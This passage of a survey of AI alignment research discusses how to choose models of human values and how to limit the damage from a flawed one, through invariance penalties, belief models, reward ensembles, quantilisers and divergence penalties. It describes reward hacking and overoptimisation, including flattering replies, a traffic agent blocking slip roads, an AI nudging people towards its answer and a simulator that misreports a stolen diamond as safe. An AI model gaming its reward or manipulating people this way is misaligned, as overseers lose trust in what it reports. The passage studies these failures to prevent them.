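- A chess program, or evolution by natural selection, might have a simpler goal than the operator and pursue it more competently. The program that recognises the operator would have to exclude all such rivals.
- People may not be close to maximising any simple goal. The method would then return a simple goal whose best outcomes the operator would hate. They think this less likely than the alternative, but say that it needs testing.
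- A short description in the world model's own concepts may be a strange goal in human terms.
- Nobody knows how to list the computations that take place inside a neural network, which the search for the operator requires. The researchers tried the method only on a very small example, with short lists of possible goals, policies and environments.

Another commenter pointed out a problem with how the AI would treat its own uncertainty. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that people want it to put them into a blissful coma for life. They would value the coma at 100 if they want it and at −100 if they don't, so the AI rates it at 20 on average. Suppose also that the AI rates leaving people alone at −20. It could instead ask people and do as they say. But if it judges asking by its present estimates, it expects a 60% chance of an outcome it rates at 20 and a 40% chance of one it rates at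 −20, which averages 4. Since 4 is less than 20, it would choose the coma without asking. To see the value of asking, it would have to judge each outcome by what people turned out to want.

Steiner also commented that the proposal's criteria were simple and workable, but not the ones he would choose after spending a long time with the AI and seeing how it modelled him.

### Training reward models to ignore irrelevant features

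Developers have made the most practical progress with penalties on the reward models used to train language models. If the people who compare answers tend to choose longer ones, a reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and a language model trained on those scores becomes long-winded. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) links such failures to reward models misidentifying what makes an answer good. A reward model with this flaw can be accurate on its training data and still fail in new situations. An *invariance* penalty is meant to prevent this by making the reward insensitive to features that shouldn't affect it.

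*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which designers first name the irrelevant feature. If it is length, they group the answers by length and measure how much the spread of rewards differs between groups. They multiply this difference by λ and add it to the average log loss. This penalty grows with the data, which suits the problem because more data of the same kind would contain the same bias. Wang and colleagues also tried a "conditional" version that compares the groups separately among the answers people chose and the answers they rejected.

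They tested it on flattery, using questions in which the user suggests an answer but is unsure of it. In 80% of the training pairs, they put "Yes, you are right" at the start of the better answer, and in the other 20% at the start of the worse one. They then trained language models on the resulting rewards and sampled 50 replies to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 replies contained the phrase for 93% of the questions. The basic penalty reduced this to 63%, and the conditional version to 20%. The user's suggestion was correct in these questions, so the experiment shows that the penalty can make models use the phrase less, but not that they would stop agreeing with users who were wrong.

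The penalty can also remove useful information. Wang and colleagues trained models to judge whether reviews were positive, using data in which every positive review concerned the same topic. For Yelp reviews that mentioned price, the conditional penalty reduced a measure of bias from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy from 71% to 99%. For film reviews that mentioned music, it reduced the bias from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy fell from 74% to 56%. The basic penalty raised accuracy on those film reviews to 88% but left most of the bias in place.

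Equal rewards across groups don't guarantee that the feature has no effect. A reward model could prefer long explanations and short jokes, yet give long and short answers the same distribution of rewards overall. Wang and colleagues note that their condition is necessary for invariance but not sufficient.

The larger problem is that designers have to know which feature to name. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts instead from what should matter. A large language model lists qualities such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites existing answers to make them better or worse in one of these ways. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also trains on pairs of answers that are matched with an unrelated question and labelled as ties. Because neither answer is useful for that question, the reward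 model learns not to favour one for its style.

The score includes a second kind of log loss for ties, with λ = 1. A tied pair adds 0.69, the minimum, if both answers get equal rewards, and 1.13 if their rewards differ by 2. Every tied pair adds to the total, so this penalty also grows as developers add data.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this on RewardBench, a set of comparisons in which one answer is known to be better. One 9-billion-parameter model was 81.2% accurate with ordinary training, 82.5% with an earlier method of removing irrelevant features, and 87.8% with their method. Their method helped most on questions about safety and reasoning and made little difference on ordinary chat. It also did better than the earlier method on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that leave an answer's meaning unchanged. But even the improved reward model was about 20% less accurate on the reworded answers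 than on the originals, so it was still quite sensitive to irrelevant features.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised setting, the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of features that should matter, and only weakly on the number that shouldn't. The proof assumes that a rewrite changes one quality and leaves irrelevant features unchanged. They recognise that real rewrites don't behave like this, since making an answer clearer can also change its length. The tied pairs are partly meant to deal with such changes.

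In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the reward model's internal description of an answer into two parts and let the reward depend on only one. A second program tries to predict people's choices from the other part, and training changes that part until the program can't. The aim is to keep everything relevant in the part that determines the reward, and everything else in the other, without naming either kind of feature in advance.

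In a test similar to the one with "Yes, you are right", they added a stock opening phrase to most of the preferred answers in the training data. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points, and theirs fell by 1.7. The design doesn't fully explain this success, because the phrase helps to predict which answers people chose, and the method would therefore seem to put it into the part that determines the reward.

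Yang and colleagues also used four reward models to train language models on mathematics and checked the final answers. Before this training, the language model got 66.9% of the answers right.

| Reward model | How often it prefers the better answer | Final answers correct after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM (learns features tied to reaching a goal) | 68.3% | 72.5% |
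| InfoRM (limits how much information the reward can use) | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM was almost as accurate as the ordinary reward model, but training on it made the language model much worse. The reward from InfoRM kept rising while the number of correct answers fell. InfoRM's penalty is meant to filter out irrelevant features, so a penalty with a sensible purpose can still produce a model that does well on an accuracy test but fails when another system optimises it.

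Developers are still trying other criteria. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) adds a score for how well an answer matches the prompt's intent, which it estimates by predicting the prompt from the answer. With a 9-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.6%.

These methods can reduce a reward model's dependence on length, stock phrases and other features that designers, or a language model helping them, can vary without changing how good an answer is. They are much less useful when people are wrong about the quality itself. Suppose labellers can't follow two proofs and choose whichever looks more rigorous. Even if designers match the proofs for length and style, the labellers will still choose wrongly. A language model that rewrites proofs to be "more accurate" may make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues say in a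 footnote that by "true" they mean what the user believes is true. A human simulator that copied a careful viewer, indifferent to length and flattery, could satisfy every invariance penalty described here and still report that a stolen diamond was safe.

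## Choosing human models by how people understand people

Designers could take the criterion for selecting a human model from people instead of writing a penalty in advance. A model would score well if it described people as they describe one another, or as they would like an AI to describe them. In the lottery example, more data could not settle why the ticket buyer buys tickets, but her friends might settle it at once by saying that she overestimates her chances.

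Judgements like this could supply the normative assumptions that, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, we can't get from behaviour. The difficulty is getting an AI to apply these judgements to a huge number of candidate models that nobody will read.

### The artificial intentional stance

Steiner wants an AI to be able to take Dennett's intentional stance, and calls this ability an artificial intentional stance. Such an AI would turn raw data, such as video, into a description of people who believe and want things.

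He starts with a simple design that he thinks would fail. The AI learns whatever model of the world predicts best, and the designers add a rule that one object in the model, a person, is an agent with desires. Suppose the person wants to eat a strawberry. The rule covers her but not the strawberry or the eating, which the AI still describes in its own terms. An AI that represented the strawberry as a collection of molecules might count it as eaten once the molecules reached her stomach, even through a tube.

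When people think about someone wanting a strawberry, they also think of the strawberry in human terms, as something a person could pick, buy or taste. Steiner relates this to James J. Gibson's idea of *affordances*, the actions a thing makes available to someone. Most of us see a door as something to open or lock, while an experienced thief may see ways to get past it. Steiner concludes that, as well as modelling people, the AI needs to model the whole world in terms of its affordances for them.

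Assistance games have a related problem. They assume that a particular agent produced the AI's data, but in reality the whole universe did. If the AI can model a part of the universe larger than one human, nothing ensures that the part it treats as the agent will be a person. It might be a person together with the app that recommends her purchases.

An artificial intentional stance can't be chosen for predictive accuracy, because it is supposed to differ from the model the AI already has that predicts best. Steiner argues that human values appear only at a middling level of detail, coarser than biology and finer than population statistics, and that training for prediction alone pushes an AI towards finer detail. A commenter objected that people do care about biology, since they want healthy bodies. Steiner answered that "healthy" is itself an abstract description. Today, someone who wants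 to be healthy and someone who wants to keep all her organs as they are would make much the same choices. If doctors could offer them mechanical bodies that never fell ill, only the first might accept. An AI that had described the first person's want in terms of organs would start to mispredict her choices only when that offer was made.

Steiner also doubts that training for efficiency would work, so he concludes that the AI needs information from humans about humans. People's accounts of each other are complicated, so the AI's will be too. He says almost nothing about practical ways to build an artificial intentional stance. He also leaves open whether you should trust an AI that has such a model of you to design an unfamiliar environment it predicts you will like.

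### Teaching by example as a game

Steiner had earlier hoped to avoid needing such a deep understanding of people. He thought designers could take an AI that predicts well and add a separate skill of *reference*, which means working out what someone is pointing at. The AI would learn this skill by playing a game in which it sees some objects and has to identify the category a human would find obvious.

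Some categories are easier to convey than others. With gestures and broken Latin, you could get an ancient Roman to pick out horses, even though a program that recognises horses might have to be very long. Potassium-40, a radioactive form of potassium, is physically simple, but you would have to teach the Roman a great deal before he could recognise it. In effect, his brain has a short label for horses and a long one for potassium-40. Steiner wanted the AI to have similar labels, so that it would favour categories that are obvious to humans.

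But a short label only improves a category's starting odds, and enough data can overturn those. Steiner therefore considered a cooperative version of the game, in which the AI assumes that its examples come from another player who knows the right category and is trying to convey it, so the player's choice of examples is evidence about which category is right.

For instance, suppose that a fifth of the things people call strawberries are plastic, and a teacher shows the AI ten examples, all real. A teacher who meant to include plastic ones and picked at random would show ten real ones about 11% of the time. A teacher who meant only real fruit, but made a mistake on 1% of examples, would do so about 90% of the time. The examples therefore shift the odds by about 8 to 1 towards the teacher meaning only real fruit. If one of the ten is a plastic strawberry that fooled the teacher, the odds instead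 shift by about 3 to 1 towards the teacher meaning to include plastic ones.

Steiner recognised that human error was still a problem, but he gave up the approach for a more basic reason, which is that the AI has to know who the other player is. Examples reach it through a chain that includes the teacher's intention, her eyesight, a camera and a computer file. If the AI treats this whole process as the player, it may again learn the category of things that people think are strawberries. The designers want it to treat the human as the player, but telling it which part of the world is the human is an act of reference, so the AI would already need the skill that the game was supposed to teach.

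He decided that the AI had to start by modelling humans, then tried to work out how it could model them on their own terms rather than as ideal agents with defects. The models he imagined were too detailed for any single object in them to be "the values". What people call good depends on context, just as what they call a heap does. An AI that found "goodness" in a human-like map of the world would still have to turn it into plans.

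### Armstrong's partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann proved the theorem about planners and rewards, responded to it by looking for preferences inside people's heads. His research agenda aims to build a *utility function*, a rating of every possible world, for one person at one time. According to the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI does most of the inference about preferences, while people build in the right assumptions and methods.

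The agenda starts from *partial preferences*. These are comparisons a person makes in their mental model of a situation, between versions that differ in one respect, as in "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)". Armstrong counts partial preferences as what the person wants, and acknowledges that this is a normative assumption. The assumption avoids the theorem because the theorem concerns behaviour, and two people could behave the same way while having different mental models.

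In outline, the AI would do the following:

1. Identify the person's partial preferences and how strongly she holds each one. Few of them will be in her mind at any moment, so most come from how she would answer simple hypothetical questions. Longer or stranger questioning could create preferences that she didn't have before.
2. Work out what her thoughts refer to. To learn what "rich" means in her mental model, the AI looks at which facts about the world the relevant part of her thinking predicts.
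3. Group similar preferences, extend them to cover all possible worlds, and put them on a common scale.
4. Adjust their weights using her *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about her own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous.
5. Add up the weighted preferences.

Suppose the ticket buyer's liking for tickets has a weight of 3 and her wish to keep the money has a weight of 2 (both numbers are invented). Without adjustment, the AI would conclude that she is better off buying. If she also wishes big jackpots tempted her less, and this meta-preference halves the first weight to 1.5, the AI would conclude that she is better off keeping the money.

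Armstrong expects the method to have some protection against disasters because it uses all of a person's preferences. If her views on pain and personal growth together favoured killing everyone, her strong preference against killing everyone would count against that conclusion. He would also give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, where people's usual associations between concepts may no longer hold.

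The agenda also addresses the nearest-unblocked problem. Patching alone leaves the failures that designers can't foresee, so Armstrong wants each patch to come with a reason. For example, an AI shouldn't always believe what people say they want, because their statements can differ from their mental models. An AI that understood this reason could correct for similar differences in cases nobody had foreseen. This can work only if Armstrong's definition of preferences is right and the AI is trying to follow it.

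Armstrong gave the whole approach at least a 10% chance of being a possible route to safe AI. One commenter doubted the third step. He values positive conscious experiences but can't tell which physical systems have them, and he didn't see how standard machine learning could extend his preference to every possible world. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet, and said the problem belonged in the second step.

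### How people want to be modelled

Steiner likes Armstrong's agenda more than most proposals of its kind, but thinks it relies too heavily on hand-designed parts. In image recognition, researchers spent years designing features by hand, but much larger models with more computing power then did better. He compares the agenda to drawing the blueprint of a dam before learning how water and concrete behave.

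He suspects that the early steps hide much of the difficulty. To extract a partial preference, an AI has to know which mental model the person is using, and that may already require an artificial intentional stance. He also distrusts meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. He thinks the agenda needs meta-preferences because it relies on asking people many separate questions, without building a single model of them that could make their answers consistent.

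Steiner and Armstrong also describe the AI's target differently. Steiner sees humans as clusters of atoms, and preferences appear only when someone describes those atoms at a coarser level. Once designers have chosen a human model and a way of reading values from it, the AI has no further "actual preferences" to check its answer against. Armstrong prefers to say that people lack *consistent* preferences, and that the AI should find a good approximation to their contradictory ones.

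In *Goodhart*, an essay that sums up his later thinking, Steiner says that choosing a human model should look like learning how humans want to be modelled. He explains in a separate comment that the AI would have to use the preferences it has inferred from people to choose its next model of them. It might plan with its most accurate model of the world, but decide what people want using a different model that is closer to how they want to be understood. He hasn't turned this into a formal procedure. Any formula he could write at that stage would contain terms such as "how agent-shaped a model is", which would leave the hard problems unsolved.

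### Modelling what an evaluator believes

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) works out the mathematics of a narrower task, interpreting feedback from people who may be wrong about what an AI did. The paper cites a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because on video it seemed to be holding the ball. A learner that took this approval at face value would conclude that they wanted the hand in front of the ball, while one that accounted for their mistaken belief could conclude that they wanted the hand to grasp it.

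A *human belief model* has four parts:

- a list of features that the person cares about
- how strongly each feature is present in anything the AI might do
- how strongly the person believes each feature is present, given what she observes
- any limits on her values that the designers know in advance

If the person gives feature i the value rᵢ, then

true value = Σ (true strength of feature i) × rᵢ

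feedback = Σ (believed strength of feature i) × rᵢ

The learner has the feedback and the belief model. It uses the second equation to find the values rᵢ, then uses the first to calculate the true value of anything the AI might do.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator judges code that an AI has written. The features and their strengths below come from that example. The feedback is invented, and comes from an evaluator who values a security vulnerability at −10, a syntax error at −2, simplicity at 1 and validity at 3.

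| Code | Vulnerability (believed) | Syntax error (believed) | Simplicity (believed) | Validity (believed) | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Code D contains a vulnerability, but the evaluator misses it. The learner can work out from D that validity is worth 3, then from A that a syntax error is worth −2, and from B that simplicity is worth 1. The feedback on C agrees with these values. But because the evaluator never believed she was looking at a vulnerability, the learner can't tell whether one is worth −10, 0 or 10. If it settled on 10, an AI that maximised the learned values would add vulnerabilities on purpose.

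Lang and Forré define the *ambiguity* as the set of all differences between the true values and other values that fit the feedback equally well. In this example, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator also judges code E, which is valid and has a vulnerability that she notices. Her feedback is −7, so a vulnerability must be worth −10. The learner can then work out that D is worth −7, although she rated it 3.

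If the learner ignored her beliefs, its data would contain two pieces of code with the same real features, one rated 3 and the other −7. The best single prediction for both is −2, which implies that a vulnerability is worth −5. If she missed nine vulnerabilities for each one she noticed, the estimated value of a vulnerability would be only −1.

Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the true features of everything the AI might do can be built by adding, subtracting and scaling combinations of features that the person has at some point believed she saw. So she can make many mistakes, as long as she sometimes notices each kind of flaw. The proof assumes that an action's value is a weighted sum of its features, and that the belief model correctly describes what she noticed.

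Nobody knows a real evaluator's full list of features, so the paper relaxes the second assumption. One belief model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the other allows. If a model covers the evaluator's real one and has no ambiguity, the learner can use it to find the right values, even if the model's features differ from the evaluator's.

A larger model can cover more possibilities but may introduce more ambiguity. In another example, an evaluator watches a hand and a button on a small grid from below, so she can't tell some scenes from their mirror images. Suppose the model allows pressing to be worth 1 in one scene and −1 in its mirror image. The two values cancel out in her feedback, so the learner can't rule out these values. Assuming that mirrored scenes have equal value removes this ambiguity, but the designers have to supply that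 assumption.

In practice, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from inside a large neural network, since other researchers have found that such networks represent many human concepts in a simple form. The designers would also need a version of the network that represents what the evaluator believes. If she is missing information, they can give the network only what she saw. If she sees everything but doesn't understand it, they could instruct the network to imitate a typical evaluator, train it further, or use an earlier and less capable version. But a network that imitates someone in its answers may not represent that person's beliefs internally. Researchers have sometimes detected from a network's internal workings that a statement it produced is false. The proposal assumes that the network's internal representations also match the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré call this their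 "most precarious assumption" and report no experiments on it.

A belief model may also have to include evaluators' prior beliefs about which answers are right. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), evaluators are likely to have such beliefs, and researchers have rarely investigated their effects in work on supervising very capable AI.

### The regress objection

All these proposals require judging whether a human model describes people in the right way. People can't check every candidate, so a program trained on their judgements would have to do most of the checking. But that program is itself a human model, because it predicts which descriptions people would accept, so designers need a criterion for choosing it too.

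If designers choose the judge for its predictive accuracy, they face the original problem again, because people sometimes prefer a flattering account of themselves to a true one, and the judge that predicts them best will reproduce this preference. If designers choose the judge by asking whether people would endorse the way it judges, they need a second learned judge, and then a third to assess the second. They can end this sequence with a rule they wrote themselves, but a rule fixed in advance may miss bad models or penalise the intended one. Or they can let the AI's current model of people decide how to choose the next one, but then an early mistake in the model may lead the AI to choose later models that keep the mistake.

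This problem arose in Steiner's game, where telling the AI who the other player was turned out to require reference. Lang and Forré give an even simpler example, a belief model with a single feature, "goodness". Such a model can always fit a person's values and feedback perfectly, but to write it down, designers would have to know how good everything is, which is what they wanted to learn from the feedback.

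The learner's search makes the judge's mistakes matter more. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one bad human model in 1,000. If the learner considers a million bad models, about 1,000 will get through. A second judge with the same error rate would accept only about one of those if its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's. If both judges learned from the same people, they might make the same mistakes, and nearly all 1,000 could pass both.

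An AI that acts while it learns could also change the people whose judgements it relies on. Armstrong expects people to resist being told what they really want, even when the answer is good. He suggests that if we were confident the answer was safe, we might want the AI to nudge people subtly towards it. A commenter replied that people who found out would trust the AI less. Nudging would also make people's agreement worthless as a test of the AI's model of them, since an AI with a bad model could win them over in the same way.

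### Can the regress stop?

People come to understand each other without first agreeing on a criterion for doing so. The commenter who disagreed with Steiner about biology pointed out that human brains differ in how they represent concepts, yet a visitor to a foreign country can learn local people's values reasonably well. Steiner accepted this for everyday cases, but said that people who agree about those can still disagree widely about unfamiliar ones, such as visions of utopia. People are also helped by having similar bodies and emotions, which an AI may lack. Human experience therefore shows that the regress can stop, but an AI's might still stop in the wrong place.

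The same commenter proposed that the AI look for cases where reasonable interpretations of people's values disagree, and ask people about those cases until it is confident. This is a good way to find mistakes that people can recognise. Steiner worries that the AI would ask its hardest questions, to which people may give confident but contradictory answers, or answers that protect their self-image. If it treats those answers as strong evidence, it will learn the wrong thing. He wants the AI to model the people who answer and allow for such errors, but designers then need a criterion for choosing that model.

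Armstrong argues that if people could clearly see that an outcome violated their preferences, a smart AI could see it too. In the discussion, he accepts that this assumes the AI is trying to approximate his procedure. An AI that maximised the score from a flawed judge might know that people would object and carry on anyway.

Lang and Forré hope that it is easier to learn how people form their beliefs than to learn their values directly. If each step back leads to an easier question, designers can stop at one they can answer reliably. This hope seems realistic when an evaluator can't see something, because designers can check where the camera was. It is much less convincing when she sees everything but misunderstands it, because predicting what she will fail to notice in a complicated proof may be as hard as checking the proof.

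Steiner's idea of using people's inferred preferences to choose the next human model is also defensible, because such a loop doesn't always preserve its early mistakes. Suppose the criterion is a single number, c, the weight the AI gives to what people say on reflection rather than what they do. A model chosen with weight c implies that people would want the AI to use a new weight, f(c). If f(c) = 0.3 + 0.5c, each round halves the distance to 0.6, so the AI approaches 0.6 wherever it starts. If f(c) = 2c − 0.5, each round doubles the distance from 0.5. With c limited to between 0 and 1, an AI that starts at 0.6 reaches 1 within three rounds, and one that starts at 0.4 reaches 0.

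Nobody knows which of these a real procedure would resemble. Designers could run the procedure from several starting points, without letting the AI act, and check whether the resulting models agree. If the models disagree, the starting point still matters, and designers would have to justify their choice. If they agree, people's own judgements may have corrected the early mistakes, or every run may have ended at the same flattering account of people.

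## Limiting what an agent does with any one human model

Designers may end up with a bad human model and not know it, whatever criterion they use. Some researchers therefore want to change what the agent does with the model. In the example with models P, Q, R and I, the agent harmed people because it always carried out the one plan that its model was wrong about. An agent that used several models, searched less hard or kept checking with people might have done little harm with the same models.

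### Many models and no true values

Steiner makes a philosophical case for this in *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of essays he began in 2021. The usual account of Goodhart's law compares the AI's proxy with a person's true values. Steiner thinks there are no true values to find, so he restates the law without them in *Goodhart*, the last essay of the sequence. In his version, when an AI makes the world extremely good according to one model of a person's values, the result is often bad according to other reasonable models. Suppose someone likes both dancing and the taste of sugar. Under a model that describes her life one sensation at a time, the best life might be to stay at home and eat sugar all day. That life would score very badly under a model that describes how she spends her evenings.

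Reasonable models mostly agree about ordinary situations and disagree more as situations get stranger. Steiner wants the AI to prefer plans that keep the world where the models agree, much as an engineer uses Newton's laws only at speeds where they hold. In one of his examples, nine of ten models of a person's taste in food rate a meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average is about 102, so an AI using the average would choose this meal over one that all ten models rated 8. Steiner would give more weight to the low ratings.

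This caution fits Steiner's claim that there are no true values. If exactly one of the ten models were right, and each were equally likely to be, a one-in-ten chance of a meal worth 1,000 would be a good bet. But if the models are just different ways of describing the same person, there is no true value for the tenth model to have found. Steiner thinks the idea of human preferences stops making sense in situations where the models disagree wildly, and he doesn't expect to find extraordinarily good outcomes hidden there. People who do believe in true values can reach a similar policy through the optimiser's curse, since a lone rating of 1,000 is probably a mistake.

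The AI still needs a list of reasonable models. Suppose the designers included Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed account of a person, on which she wants the opposite of what she seems to want. A plan worth 10 on the ordinary account is worth −10 on the reversed one. An AI that judged each plan by its lowest rating would never do anything she cared about, because any such plan would rate below zero on one of the accounts, while a plan she was indifferent to would rate zero on both. Steiner would exclude the reversed account because people don't want an AI to see them that way. That brings back the problem of choosing models, and he lists finding suitable ones inside a large model of the world as a problem he hasn't solved.

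### Scoring plans with several reward models

The simplest technical version is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models whose scores the designers combine. If k models give plan p the ratings U₁(p) to Uₖ(p), two cautious ways to combine them are

lowest score = min(U₁(p), …, Uₖ(p))

mean minus spread = mean of the Uᵢ(p) − λ × spread of the Uᵢ(p)

The spread can be the variance or the standard deviation, and λ sets how much it counts.

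Either rule would have prevented the harm in the earlier example. P rates plan x at 100, but Q and R rate it at −50. The lowest score is therefore −50 for x, as it is for plans y and z, while the familiar plan's lowest score is 10. An agent that used only the three bad models would choose the familiar plan, even though the designers had never found the intended model. But if P, Q and R all rated another plan, w, at 60, its lowest score would be 60 and its spread would be zero, so the agent would carry out w regardless of its real value.

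In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested both rules on language models. (Overoptimisation means pushing a learned reward so far that its score rises while the true value falls.) A large reward model stood in for people and labelled pairs of answers. The researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers, then trained an ensemble of five smaller reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. For each prompt, a language model generated up to 12,500 answers, and the researchers selected the one the ensemble scored highest.

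Ensembles chose answers that the large model scored higher than those a single small model chose, by about 75% with the flipped labels and about 30% with clean ones. Neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, but a plain average did with flipped labels. When Coste and colleagues trained the language model on the ensemble's scores, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for departing from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and performance suffered.

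This experiment suits ensembles because the researchers flipped labels at random, and five models are unlikely to learn all the same mistakes from random errors. But if people consistently prefer confident wrong answers, all five models will learn that preference.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found such shared errors using labels from people. They trained five base language models that differed only in their random seeds, and built five reward models on each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models built on different base models each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Ensembles built on different base models worked better than ensembles that shared one, and both worked better than a single reward model.

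Even the better ensembles had faults that optimisation made worse. Language models trained to write factual summaries made them too short, and those trained to write summaries people liked made them too long. Assistants trained to be helpful used formulaic answers too often. Every reward model in the ensemble made similar mistakes, so the mistakes couldn't be detected from the spread of their scores.

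Ratings from different models are also hard to compare. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so scores of 1 and 2 fit the comparisons as well as scores of 101 and 102. If all of one model's scores are lower than another's, the lowest score in the ensemble never comes from the second model. Eisenstein and colleagues address this by adding a small penalty that pulls the scores towards zero. They found that taking the lowest score worked less well than their other ways of combining scores.

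Ensembles need extra memory and computing, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a design that needs less of both because several scoring parts share one network. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that models with more in common share more of their errors, so these parts may catch fewer of each other's errors than separate models would.

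### Choosing at random from the better plans

A *quantiliser* uses a single human model but doesn't look for the best plan. Taylor wrote about the idea in 2016. The designers choose a distribution of plans that they trust, such as the plans a person might come up with, and a fraction q. The agent ranks these plans by the model's rating and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If the trusted distribution gives plan p the probability γ(p), the quantiliser's probability is

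π(p) = γ(p)/q if p is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise

No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. So if H(p) is the harm that a plan does, and is never negative,

average harm under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × average harm under the trusted distribution

For example, if plans from the trusted distribution do $10 of damage on average, a quantiliser with q = 1% does at most $1,000 on average. This limit holds even if designers don't know which plans are harmful, or how. A maximiser has no such limit, because it may choose a plan that the trusted distribution would almost never produce.

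The table shows how the choice of q affects the results of a quantiliser that draws on the plans from the earlier example. One plan in 100,000 had an extreme error, and the plans' true values average zero.

| q | Share of chosen plans with an extreme error | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.4 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 2.5 |
| 0.001% | 100% | 0 |

With q at 1%, the agent gets most of the available benefit and rarely picks a plan with an extreme error. With q at 0.001%, it picks only plans with extreme errors. This matches a result that Kwa and colleagues proved about plans above a reward threshold. They say the result could describe an agent that chooses at random among acceptable actions. In practice, designers don't know how common extreme errors are, so they can't read the best q from a table.

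A quantiliser gives little protection against errors that are common in the trusted distribution. Suppose 2% of a person's ordinary answers are flattering, and the human model overrates all of them. With q = 1%, the top-rated 1% of answers could all be flattery without violating the bound. Repeated use also weakens the bound. If an agent makes ten decisions with q = 10% each time, a sequence of choices can become ten billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution.

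### Penalties for moving away from trusted behaviour

Developers of language models usually use a penalty instead. They start with a reference policy π₀, such as a model trained on good examples, and look for a policy π that maximises

average rating under π − λ·D(π‖π₀)

D measures how far π has moved from π₀, usually as the KL divergence. For a quantiliser this equals ln(1/q), or 4.6 with q = 1%. Unlike a quantiliser, a limit on KL doesn't cap the ratio of π to π₀ for each plan. Suppose the reference model produces a worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores that answer at a billion. A new model that produces it once in 10,000 times has a KL divergence of only about 0.0004, yet its average score is about 99,000 higher. Kwa and colleagues proved that this failure can occur when errors are heavy-tailed.

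Kwa and colleagues also looked for an answer like this in a real reward model, using a program that repeatedly changed a text to raise its score. The best text it found scored only about 1.9 points above the starting model's average, and the starting model was extremely unlikely to write it. Using that text 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35. So the penalty would have worked against this text, although they say that a more powerful search might find worse ones.

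Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ π(p)·(π(p)/π₀(p) − 1)

This uses the ratio π(p)/π₀(p) itself, where KL uses its logarithm, so it grows much faster than KL when π makes a rare plan common. They assume that ratings and true values have a correlation of r, greater than zero, under the reference policy. They also assume that π never does anything that the reference policy would never do. They then prove that

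gain in true value ≥ (1/r)·(gain in rating − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

Each gain is relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations under that policy. If r = 0.8 and the rating has gone up by 1, then at χ² = 1 the true value has gone up by at least 0.5. At χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true value may have fallen.

In the example of the worthless answer, the billion-point score makes the standard deviation of the ratings about a million. The gain of 99,000 is therefore only 0.099 standard deviations, and √χ² is also 0.099. Since r is close to zero, the penalty cancels nearly the whole gain, so making the answer more common barely raises the training objective.

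Laidlaw and colleagues want to penalise changes in the situations an agent reaches, as well as changes in its choices. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent slightly reduced each dose of insulin to save money. Its choices were close to the reference policy's, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. They tested the penalties in this task and four others. In a traffic task, the agent was rated on average speed, and without a penalty it blocked the slip roads so that cars on the motorway could go faster.

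The table shows the true reward, where higher is better. Traffic and diabetes scores are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on choices | χ² on situations and choices | Trained on the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
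| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The fifth task was training a language model. Each conversation consists of a single answer, so the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. A larger reward model supplied the "true" reward, which reached 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference model and 9.16 without a penalty.

These results are good, but the researchers reported each penalty at the weight that gave the highest true reward, which designers can't measure in practice. Their formula for the weight doesn't solve this, because it depends on r, the correlation with what people really want. If designers estimate r from people's approval, and people approve of the wrong things, the estimate will be too high and the penalty too weak. A penalty also preserves any fault the reference policy already has.

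### An agent that doesn't know its own reward

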